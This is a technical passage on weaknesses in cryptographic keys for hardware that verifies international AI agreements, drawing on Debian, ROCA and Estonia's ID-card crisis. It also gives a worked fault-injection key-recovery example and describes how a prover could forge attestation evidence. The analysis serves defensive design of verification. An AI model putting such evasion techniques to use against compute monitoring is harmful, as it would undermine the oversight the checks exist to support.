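Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result with twelve models and 224 shorter problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement they would have if their failures were independent, and less than 30% if one model wrote the whole group. This is a problem for a verifier that relies on having different suppliers, because suppliers that use the same AI models may make the same mistakes.

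#### What carries over to keys

These experiments are an imperfect guide to key generators. Two sound generators produce different keys, so a device cannot compare their outputs and take a majority vote. A prover also looks for a flaw in each layer instead of trying inputs at random, and the flaws can differ.

Still, the main lesson probably applies, because key generation has difficult steps too. CompleteFTP and a second, unidentified program both produced primes with regular blocks of zeros, and Trail of Bits suspects that more programs have the same fault. The libraries should therefore have separate authors and also use different methods for the difficult steps, for instance RSA in one layer and elliptic curves in another. Libraries with different names can also share code, since BoringSSL and LibreSSL both started as copies of OpenSSL.

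The evidence favours using two or three well-reviewed libraries with different origins and avoiding home-made code. Baker and colleagues propose shared open-source chip designs, which would be compatible with this approach as long as the network taps and sensors used different designs.

### What each measure would have stopped

Designers can also change how devices make and use keys, so that a flaw in one library matters less whichever approach they choose.

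| Measure | Would it have stopped the Debian bug? | Would it have stopped ROCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing several random sources | Yes, if the mixing happened outside OpenSSL | No |
| Key generation that the verifier can check | Yes, if the prover could not record the exchange | Yes, because it uses elliptic-curve keys |
| Joint keys from several chips | Yes, if one chip had a sound generator | Yes, because it uses elliptic-curve keys |
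| RSA and ECDSA signatures on each statement | No | Yes |
| Deterministic or hedged nonces | Only for strong keys that leaked through their nonces | No |
| Keys made elsewhere and imported | Only if the other machine had a sound generator | Yes |

### Mixing random sources

A device can hash the outputs of several random sources together to make its seed. If one source supplies 256 unpredictable bits, the seed is unpredictable even if the others return only zeros. The hashing takes almost no time, but an extra noise circuit takes up space on a chip.

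Mixing random sources outside a library protects against flaws in the library's own mixing. Debian's patch disabled the mixing inside OpenSSL, so feeding it another source would not have helped. A program would have been safe if it had hashed OpenSSL's output together with bytes taken directly from the operating system. Better randomness would not have helped with ROCA, because the fault was in how the affected library built its primes.

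The verifier can be one of the sources of randomness, but the prover must not see its contribution. If a device's own generator has only 32,767 possible outputs and the prover reads the verifier's bytes as they cross the prover's network, it can hash each output with those bytes and find the key in seconds. An inspector could keep those bytes private by connecting directly to the device when it is installed.

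The prover has a similar worry, because the verifier might be able to guess the keys of a device whose generator failed. Each side could add its own secret bytes, so that neither knows everything that went into the key even if the device's generator fails completely. But nobody outside the device can see whether it used the bytes it received.

### Keys that the verifier can check

*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem for the small tokens people use to log in to websites. It cites the Infineon flaw as one reason not to trust such tokens blindly. The token and the user's browser generate the key together, and the browser can confirm that the key is properly random without learning it.

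We can illustrate how this can work with the numbers from the earlier DSA example. Private numbers are exponents of 2, and all results are remainders on division by 23. The verifier takes the browser's role.

1. The verifier picks 5 and sends a hash of it (with some random padding), which commits it to the number without revealing it.
2. The device picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16.
3. The verifier reveals the 5. The device checks it against the hash and adds the two numbers to get its private key, 9.
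4. The verifier works out the public key as 16 × 2⁵ = 512, which leaves remainder 6. The device's own public key, 2⁹ = 512, must leave the same remainder.

With numbers as large as those used in practice, the verifier cannot work out the 4 or the 9. The device cannot steer the result because it had to choose the 4 before it saw the 5. If it uses any key other than the 9, the check in step 4 fails. Because the verifier's number is random, every key in the range is equally likely, even if the device's generator is badly biased.

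As with mixing, the exchange has to be private. If the device's number is guessable and the prover records the verifier's number in step 3, the prover can add the two.

A chip may also need many keys. Nvidia's H100, for example, derives a new attestation key each time it starts. True2F's method could suit this case. The token derives a separate key for each website from one master key, and the browser uses the master public key to check that each new public key is correct. Dauterman and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of giving the browser a copy of the token's seed, because anyone who broke into the browser could then compute all the keys.

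True2F runs on existing tokens after a firmware change. A login takes the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23, and websites need no changes. The design does not protect against leaks through timing or other channels outside the protocol, so a leak like EUCLEAK could still expose the key. It also depends on the simple arithmetic of elliptic-curve keys. RSA is harder to check this way because the device has to prove that it built its primes properly without revealing them.

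### Keys that several chips make together

A key can also be split between chips from different suppliers, so that no chip ever holds all of it. Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *A Touch of Evil* by building Myst, a device with 120 security chips.

Suppose three chips pick the private numbers 3, 4 and 9. Each chip raises 2 to its private number and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, so the published numbers are 8, 16 and 6. The joint public key is the product of these, 8 × 16 × 6 = 768, which has remainder 9. The matching private key is the sum of the private numbers, 16. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 16 is equivalent to 5, and 2⁵ = 32 also has remainder 9. To sign, each chip uses its own private number to compute part of the signature, and the parts add up to the full signature.

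Each chip first sends the others a hash of its public value. Without this step, a dishonest chip could wait to see the 8 and the 16, then publish 9 instead of 6. The product would be 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 2. The private key for 2 is 1, so the dishonest chip would know the whole key.

The joint key is safe as long as one of the chips is sound and keeps its share of the key secret. Mavroudis and colleagues estimate that if each chip fails with probability p, all k chips fail with probability pᵏ. This assumes that the chips fail independently, which is doubtful if they share a library. Myst also relies on the developer who writes the software for all the chips, and one mistake in that software could make every share guessable.

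The cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, but the extra computing time was less than 1%. If every chip must take part, one broken chip stops the device from signing. Myst produces Schnorr signatures, so verifiers would need software that accepts them.

Joint keys suit an agreement between rivals better than most of the other measures. A monitoring device could contain one chip from each side's preferred supplier. Neither government would then have to trust the other's chip, and neither could forge a reading alone.

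### Two signatures on one statement

A device can sign each statement with two keys from different algorithm families, and the verifier can require both signatures to be valid. A forger then needs both private keys. If Infineon's chips had signed with both RSA and ECDSA, ROCA would have exposed the RSA key but not the ECDSA key.

Two signatures would not have helped against the Debian bug, because the same random number generator would have made both keys. An attacker who knew the process number could have computed both.

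Even in the ROCA case, the protection would have been incomplete, because Infineon's ECDSA code had the EUCLEAK flaw during the same years. A prover with the chip on its premises might have obtained both keys.

The statement also has to specify that it needs two signatures. Otherwise a forger who has only one of the keys could remove the other signature, and some verifier's software might accept what is left. Using two signatures takes more storage and code on the device and makes each message longer.

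### Safer nonces

A device can compute each signature nonce by hashing its private key with the message, as Caliptra does. This would have protected the strong DSA keys that leaked when their owners used them on Debian machines, but not keys that were guessable from the start.

These deterministic nonces create a new problem if the attacker can physically disturb the chip. In the DSA example, a chip with the private key 7 signed a message with hash 2 using the nonce 3, and the signature was (8, 1). Suppose the prover makes the chip sign the same message again and uses a voltage spike to corrupt the first number to 5. The nonce is the same, and the chip outputs (5, 5). With x for the private key and k for the nonce, the prover has two equations modulo 11:

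k = 2 + 8x

5k = 2 + 5x

Their only solution is x = 7 and k = 3, so the prover has the private key.

A hedged nonce avoids this by adding fresh random bytes to the hash. If the random number generator works, signing the same message twice gives two different nonces. If the generator fails, the private key still makes the nonce unpredictable. Hedging adds very little computation, so designers have little reason to choose either of the older methods.

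Hedging does not stop EUCLEAK, because the nonce leaks during the calculation. An outsider also cannot tell whether a chip hedges its nonces, and a malicious chip could choose nonces that reveal its key to someone who knows what to look for. True2F prevents a chip from leaking its key this way by having the token and the browser choose each nonce jointly, which doubles the token's main calculation for each signature.

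### Keys made elsewhere

Some YubiKey owners avoided ROCA by generating keys on a computer and copying them into the device, but this moves the risk to the computer. A key generated with Debian's faulty OpenSSL would have been guessable even if the device's own generator were perfect.

Copying a private key might also leave parts of it in the computer's memory or on its disk, which is why Dauterman and colleagues decided against this method. In an AI agreement, neither side could accept a key that the other had generated alone. The two sides could generate the keys together on a computer both had inspected, then destroy the computer. But the prover might then claim that the verifier had kept a copy of the keys.

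### New code in every layer

Manufacturers will soon have to replace the signature code in all these devices. A large enough quantum computer could compute private keys from RSA and elliptic-curve public keys, so governments are moving to algorithms that should resist it. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published standards for two such signature algorithms. ML-DSA, the general-purpose one, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand better, but its signatures are much larger.

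NIST's draft timetable would phase out RSA and elliptic-curve signatures between 2030 and 2035. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants most new equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum algorithms from 2027. Verification hardware has to change early because it stays in use for so long.

Migrating to ML-DSA could undo some of the diversity of code that designers have built up. Chips, logs and sensors that now use different, well-tested code would all get new ML-DSA code within a few years. OpenSSL added ML-DSA in April 2025, and Caliptra's second version has a circuit for it. Some products will probably adapt the sample code that the algorithm's designers published, and would share any mistakes in it.

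In 2019, Thomas Pornin, a co-designer of the Falcon signature scheme, announced that the team's code had drawn some of its random numbers from the wrong distribution. The signatures verified correctly but leaked information about the private key. NIST later selected Falcon for standardization.

ML-DSA improves on RSA in two ways. Its signing is hedged by default, and its key generation is fully specified, so a 32-byte seed always gives the same key pair. A tester can feed the same seed to a chip and to an unrelated library and compare the results. The test would expose a chip that took a shortcut like Infineon's, if the chip uses the same code for its real keys. It would not reveal a bad source of seeds, such as a generator with Debian's fault.

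#### Whether to keep the old signature as well

Government agencies disagree about whether devices should sign with both an old and a new algorithm during the transition. Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI have recommended using both, except for hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA. They worry that the new mathematics and code have been tested less. In 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition, in a weekend on a laptop.

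The NSA says it trusts ML-DSA on its own and does not require a second signature. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has argued that combining old and new signatures makes systems more complicated and requires a second migration later to remove the old algorithm. The old signature will also offer no protection once a suitable quantum computer exists. NIST allows both single and combined signatures.

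The agencies' advice is for organisations that want their own devices to be secure, and the objection about complexity is reasonable for them. The case for two signatures is stronger in an AI agreement, because the prover has a reason to search the new code for flaws and to keep quiet about any it finds. Long-used ECDSA code would be a useful backup while ML-DSA code is new.

Signing with two keys protects against a flawed library only if the keys have separate origins. Caliptra derives its ECDSA and ML-DSA identity keys from the same device secret. If a factory computer generated that secret badly, the prover could compute both keys and sign a false report with each. Keeping the second key in a separate chip, with a seed from another source, would cost more but protect against this.

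## How to replace keys and judge old evidence after a flaw is found

A software update changes only the code that generates future keys. Keys that the old code generated stay in files, chips and certificates until somebody replaces them. After the Debian bug, a website's administrator had to install the corrected package, generate a new key pair and usually obtain a new certificate. Even then, as Yilek and colleagues explain, an attacker who had computed the old private key could keep using it with the old certificate, because most programs that connect to websites did not check whether the issuer had revoked the certificate.

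### How slowly people replace weak keys

In earlier studies of serious software flaws, administrators typically fixed half of the vulnerable machines within 10 to 20 days. Administrators replaced Debian's weak keys much more slowly. Of the web servers that had a weak key four days after the announcement, 30% still had one almost six months later. The figure is 49% if each certificate counts only once, because organisations that used one certificate on several servers tended to act sooner.

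Yilek and colleagues think much of the later progress came from ordinary expiry, since certificates lasted only a year or two. But in 34 cases, a site got a new certificate that still contained a weak key. In 24 of them, a certification authority had signed the same weak key again, and in another five it had signed a different weak key. The large authorities were trying to detect such keys, but they either did not always check or missed some. As late as 2022, a message on an industry mailing list, *SCXX Ballot proposal*, called for clearer rules because some authorities had lacked sufficient safeguards against Debian and ROCA keys.

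Weak keys survive longest where nothing forces anyone to replace them. For *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Hanno Böck tested the public keys that domain owners publish so that mail providers can check signatures on email. Of 355,055 records with RSA keys, 855 (0.24%) had a weak key from Debian's broken generator. Those 855 records contained only 22 different keys, and 777 of the records had the same key, mostly because they pointed to a single company, Cakemail. Other weak keys belonged to Cisco, Oracle and Entrust, which sells certificates. The standard for these signatures came out in 2007, before Debian fixed the generator, and it does not require anyone to change keys. Böck suspects that many companies set up a key that year and never changed it.

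The Czech email provider Seznam did not believe his report at first. Its security team argued that it was not using the key. But a forger doesn't need the owner to use a key, because mail providers will accept signatures that match it as long as the public key remains published.

CompleteFTP's customers behaved similarly. According to Trail of Bits, the number of servers with weak RSA keys rose from December 2016 until the company replaced the faulty code in March 2019. The number of servers running a faulty version has fallen steadily since then, but the proportion with weak keys has levelled off. The company did not release a version that tests a server's existing keys and warns the owner until May 2026, after Trail of Bits had reported the flaw.

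### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia could not wait for its keys to expire. Its residents use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to about 1,500 state services and 5,000 private ones. RIA, the agency in charge of the state's information systems, learned of ROCA from the researchers on 30 August 2017.

Estonia might have learned of the flaw earlier. Austria had cancelled certificates that one provider issued before 9 June 2017 and had written to Estonia about it. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) first decided that the letter did not concern Estonian cards, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed that he had warned Estonia in June. The Estonian agencies replied that his information had been very vague.

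The government told the public about the flaw in early September, six weeks before local elections in which people could vote online with their ID cards. On 6 September, the National Electoral Committee decided that online voting would go ahead. RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November* (2017) set out the plan for the cards and advised regular users to switch to mobile ID in October. Voting ended on 15 October, and 186,034 people voted online. This was a record 31.7% of all votes, according to Cybernetica's *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software during*.

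The researchers publicly announced the flaw the next day. In RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017), an official of the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, said the announcement gave it no reason to suspend certificates. RIA released the software for updating cards on 25 October, and Goodin notes that Estonia kept issuing affected cards until then. Five days later, the researchers published their full method. The cabinet met for more than five hours on 2 November and decided to suspend the certificates of nearly 760,000 cards at midnight the following night. The prime minister called this "the only conceivable decision", according to ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight*.

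People had updated about 40,000 cards by then. Six days after the suspension, the total was about 180,000, with some 144,500 updated over the internet and the rest at police service points (ERR News, *Ratas*). By 8 December, it was 327,000, less than half of the cards affected (RIA, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). The authorities planned to revoke the remaining certificates permanently on 1 April 2018. About 120,000 of the suspended cards belonged to children, many of whom would not have needed the electronic functions (RIA, *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*).

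Estonians replaced nearly half of their weak keys in about six weeks, whereas the website owners in the Debian survey took about six months to replace half of their weak certificates. The comparison is rough, but one likely reason for the difference is that suspended ID cards stopped working online, while websites with weak keys kept working normally.

#### Why Estonia chose elliptic curves

According to CRoCS, the owner of an affected device could install a software update, replace the device, import a key made elsewhere, switch to another algorithm, or use an RSA key length that the attack did not affect. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains why most of these would not have worked in Estonia. The company, which worked on the solution, estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year. Cards had to generate their own keys for their signatures to be legally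 binding, which ruled out importing keys. The chip could not generate 3,072-bit RSA keys, but it supported elliptic curves, which ROCA did not affect.

Two earlier decisions made the switch much easier. Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, built to correct wrongly coded certificates. Mobile ID had also moved to elliptic curves some years before, so most of the country's signing software could handle the new keys. However, the update system had not been designed for so many cards at once.

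Mobile ID also let people keep using online services while their cards were suspended, but its users increased by only 26,000 at short notice, to 160,000. The government has since recommended developing more alternatives to the card. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) adds that the disruption would have been much worse if each card had not carried several cryptographic libraries.

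### Keys that nobody can replace

TPMs with the ROCA flaw were easier to repair than the cards in one respect, because their makers could often correct the firmware. They were harder to repair in another, because owners had to get the update from the computer's manufacturer, according to an LWN article on ROCA. YubiKey 4 tokens did not allow firmware changes, so Yubico offered free replacements.

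After updating a TPM, the owner still has to make it generate a new storage root key and new attestation keys. Anyone who computes the old storage root key can still decrypt a copy of the old encrypted keys.

The endorsement key, by contrast, is permanent. Infineon says its factory generated these keys with a sound method. If it had used the flawed one, every chip would have kept a guessable endorsement key even after a firmware fix, and a verifier could no longer have trusted a new attestation key that arrived over a network. The owner would have had to replace the chip unless an inspector at the machine read the new key from the chip and recorded it.

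Nvidia's H100 has the same limitation because its identity key is also permanent. If these keys were guessable, replacing thousands of AI chips would be so expensive that the parties would probably give up on-chip attestation for that generation and rely on inspectors, meters and reruns instead. Designers could reduce this risk by letting an inspector add a second identity key to a chip after manufacture.

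### Eight months of notice

The researchers found ROCA at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February. They agreed to wait eight months before telling the public, while Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives companies 90 days. The longer delay gave Infineon's customers time to prepare, and by 16 October Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates or guidance.

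The notice did not reach everyone who needed it. Estonia heard about the flaw from the researchers nearly seven months after Infineon did, and only 47 days before the public announcement. When the full paper came out, Gemalto still could not say clearly which of its products had the flaw. RIA concluded that the official channels had failed because they were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, not for flaws that nobody was known to have used.

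The researchers also held back their method for two weeks after the announcement so that people could change their keys. Bernstein and Lange wrote a faster attack in less than a week of that time. The announcement came with a key-testing program whose source code listed the remainders to look for, and the title of the unpublished paper named Coppersmith's method. Bernstein and Lange argue that the announcement had already revealed the critical information.

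The researchers probably could not have avoided this, since owners needed the test to find their weak keys. Publishing everything in February would have been worse, because Estonia had no update ready until late October. But once an announcement contains a test, a verifier should assume that a capable prover will have a working attack within days.

Under an AI agreement, the private notice would be a problem because the chip maker may be in the prover's country. The government there could learn of the flaw and spend eight months forging evidence before the verifier heard about it. The agreement could therefore require suppliers to report any flaw in key generation to both sides on the same day, even if nobody seems to have exploited it. Independent researchers would have no such duty, but a joint contact point would let them warn both governments at once.

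### What a verifier should do, in order

1. Stop relying on the affected keys. The verifier removes them from the list of keys it accepts, along with every key that they certify. It includes keys that no device currently uses, for the reason Seznam's team overlooked. If the verifier can't tell whether a device has the flaw, it treats the device as affected until someone has tested it.
2. Preserve what exists. The verifier hashes its whole archive and has several outside parties sign and date the hash with unaffected keys. After that, nobody can slip in a new forgery and pass it off as an old record. The prover should also have to keep its logs and the stored results of its training runs.
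3. Switch to checks that need no keys. Inspectors read sealed meters on site and count the chips, and the verifier picks segments to rerun by rolling dice.
4. Replace the keys while an inspector watches. The inspector confirms that the device runs corrected code or a different algorithm, reads the new public key directly from the device, tests it and records it.
5. Reassess the old records, starting with those on which the verifier's most important conclusions depend.

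The verifier keeps its own list of accepted keys, which gives it a large advantage over the websites of 2008. It can reject a key immediately, without waiting for millions of browsers to check whether anyone has revoked it.

The third step will work only if the parties have arranged it beforehand. Estonia had a second system in place, but it added few users in the weeks when people most needed it. An AI agreement would have to give inspectors the right to make extra visits after a flaw is found, and the verifier would need enough trained staff to make them. The parties might also agree in advance to pause the largest training runs until the inspectors arrive. A prover would resist an open-ended pause, because a flaw in somebody else's library could then stop its work for months.

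Remote updates let many Estonians replace their keys within weeks, but are less suitable for an AI agreement. Most cardholders wanted a sound key on their own card. A prover may prefer to keep a guessable one, or to enrol a key from an ordinary computer and claim that it came from the chip. If the old key authenticates the new one, anyone who computed the old key can enrol any key they like. An inspector therefore has to be present, and a team that could handle 20 devices a day would need 50 working days for 1,000 devices. The team should begin with keys that certify other keys, then move on to devices whose evidence can't be checked any other way.

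Testing should continue after the replacement. Yilek and colleagues saw 22 servers switch from a sound key to a weak one during their survey.

### Which old records still count

A signature made with a guessable key no longer shows who made it. Some old records keep part of their value as evidence if a party with an unaffected key recorded them at the time. For example, a timestamping service receives the hash of a signed document, adds the date and signs the result with its own key.

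Cybernetica argues that timestamps protected documents signed with Estonia's flawed cards, because they can prove that someone signed before information about the flaw became available. Mets and Parsovs (2019), in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, explain that such a timestamp shows only that a signature existed by a certain time. The signer could have made it much earlier, and anyone who has the signed document can request the timestamp later. The date added by the signer's own computer is unreliable, since the signer can set that clock to any time. Mets and Parsovs suggest that the "Signed on" date in Estonia's software means "Signed before".

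Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 June, and a signed camera image has a timestamp from 10 March. Someone who computes the camera's key in July can sign a false image and write any date on it, but cannot get a timestamp from March. The timestamp therefore rules out forgers who learned of the flaw after 10 March, but not a prover who discovered it in January. Cybernetica's argument has the same gap, because it depends on nobody having known earlier, and Bernstein and Lange's best guess is that serious attackers did know.

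The March timestamp is still useful against the prover who knew about the flaw in January. Any false image must have existed by 10 March, before the prover could know what a meter inspection in April would show, so the verifier can compare the image with the inspection results.

| Record from before the flaw became known | What it still shows |
|---|---|
| Signed entry with no outside record of its date | Nothing by itself, since anyone with the key could have made it yesterday |
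| Signed entry with a timestamp from an unaffected key | The entry existed by that date |
| Log head that witnesses signed with unaffected keys | The prover has not changed earlier entries since then |
| Attestation in answer to an unpredictable challenge | Someone with the key answered at that time, but perhaps not the chip |
| Reading that matches a copy in a sealed device | The reading is as reliable as the seal |
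| Result of a rerun on the verifier's own computers | The same as before, if the prover could not predict the choice of segments |

Nothing in the table restores the evidence that attestation was meant to provide about which software a chip was running. To recover some of it, the verifier would have to rerun parts of old training runs from the prover's stored results, so the prover must preserve those results on the first day.

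Temporarily suspending a certificate can also make an invalid signature look valid. Under Estonian law, a signature made during the suspension is invalid, but if the signer gets a timestamp for it after the issuer lifts the suspension, it will appear valid. Mets and Parsovs found that the European technical standards had no way to detect this. RIA considers suspension one of the things that helped Estonia, since users could renew their cards without much trouble. An AI verifier has less reason to use it. It should permanently reject the old key and record the new one separately, so that no signature from the period in between can become acceptable later.

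### Disowning true evidence

Once a flaw is public, anyone embarrassed by a signed record can claim that somebody forged it, even without evidence that the flaw was exploited. Estonia saw a similar claim in September 2017. Nobody had reported a misused card, but the Conservative People's Party (EKRE) demanded that the country hold its local elections on paper only, arguing that the flaw opened them to manipulation (ERR News' *EKRE challenges electoral committee's decision to allow e-voting*).

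The Supreme Court rejected the party's appeal. ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections* reports that the electoral committee had to cancel some or all of the online votes and repeat the vote only if it established that someone had exploited the flaw and believed that this could have significantly affected the result.

That rule would be dangerous in an AI agreement. A forgery made with a guessable key leaves no trace, so a verifier could almost never show that the prover had exploited the flaw, and false evidence of compliance would stand. But discarding everything signed with an affected key would let a prover get a genuine record of a violation thrown out by pointing to the flaw.

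A better test is who could have made the record and who would gain from it. A prover has a motive to forge a log that shows compliance, so after a flaw such a log deserves little weight without other evidence. A prover has no motive to forge a log that shows its own violation, but a rival government might, particularly since it could compute the private key from the public key alone. The verifier therefore needs to show how it got the record. The prover's denial is quite plausible if the log arrived in an anonymous message. It is less plausible if inspectors copied the log from the prover's server with the prover's staff present, because a rival would have had to plant the entry there first.

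The parties can make it harder for the prover to disown the log later by having the prover countersign it. Each week, a senior official could sign the current log head with the prover's own key, which the prover's experts had generated with separate code. To disown the log, the prover would then have to argue that this key was compromised too. The official would confirm only that this was the log at the time, so the method would not reveal false entries. The official should also be the only person with the key, because the prover could blame a disputed signature on anyone who held a backup copy. Preneel, in *pki and eidas*, recommends backing up encryption keys but not signing keys, to help prevent signers from denying their signatures.

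Even so, a prover that discovers a flaw early has a reason to keep it secret and use it as an excuse later. The agreement could deny this excuse to any party that knew of a flaw and did not report it, but the other side would have to prove that the party knew, perhaps through a whistleblower or an internal security report.
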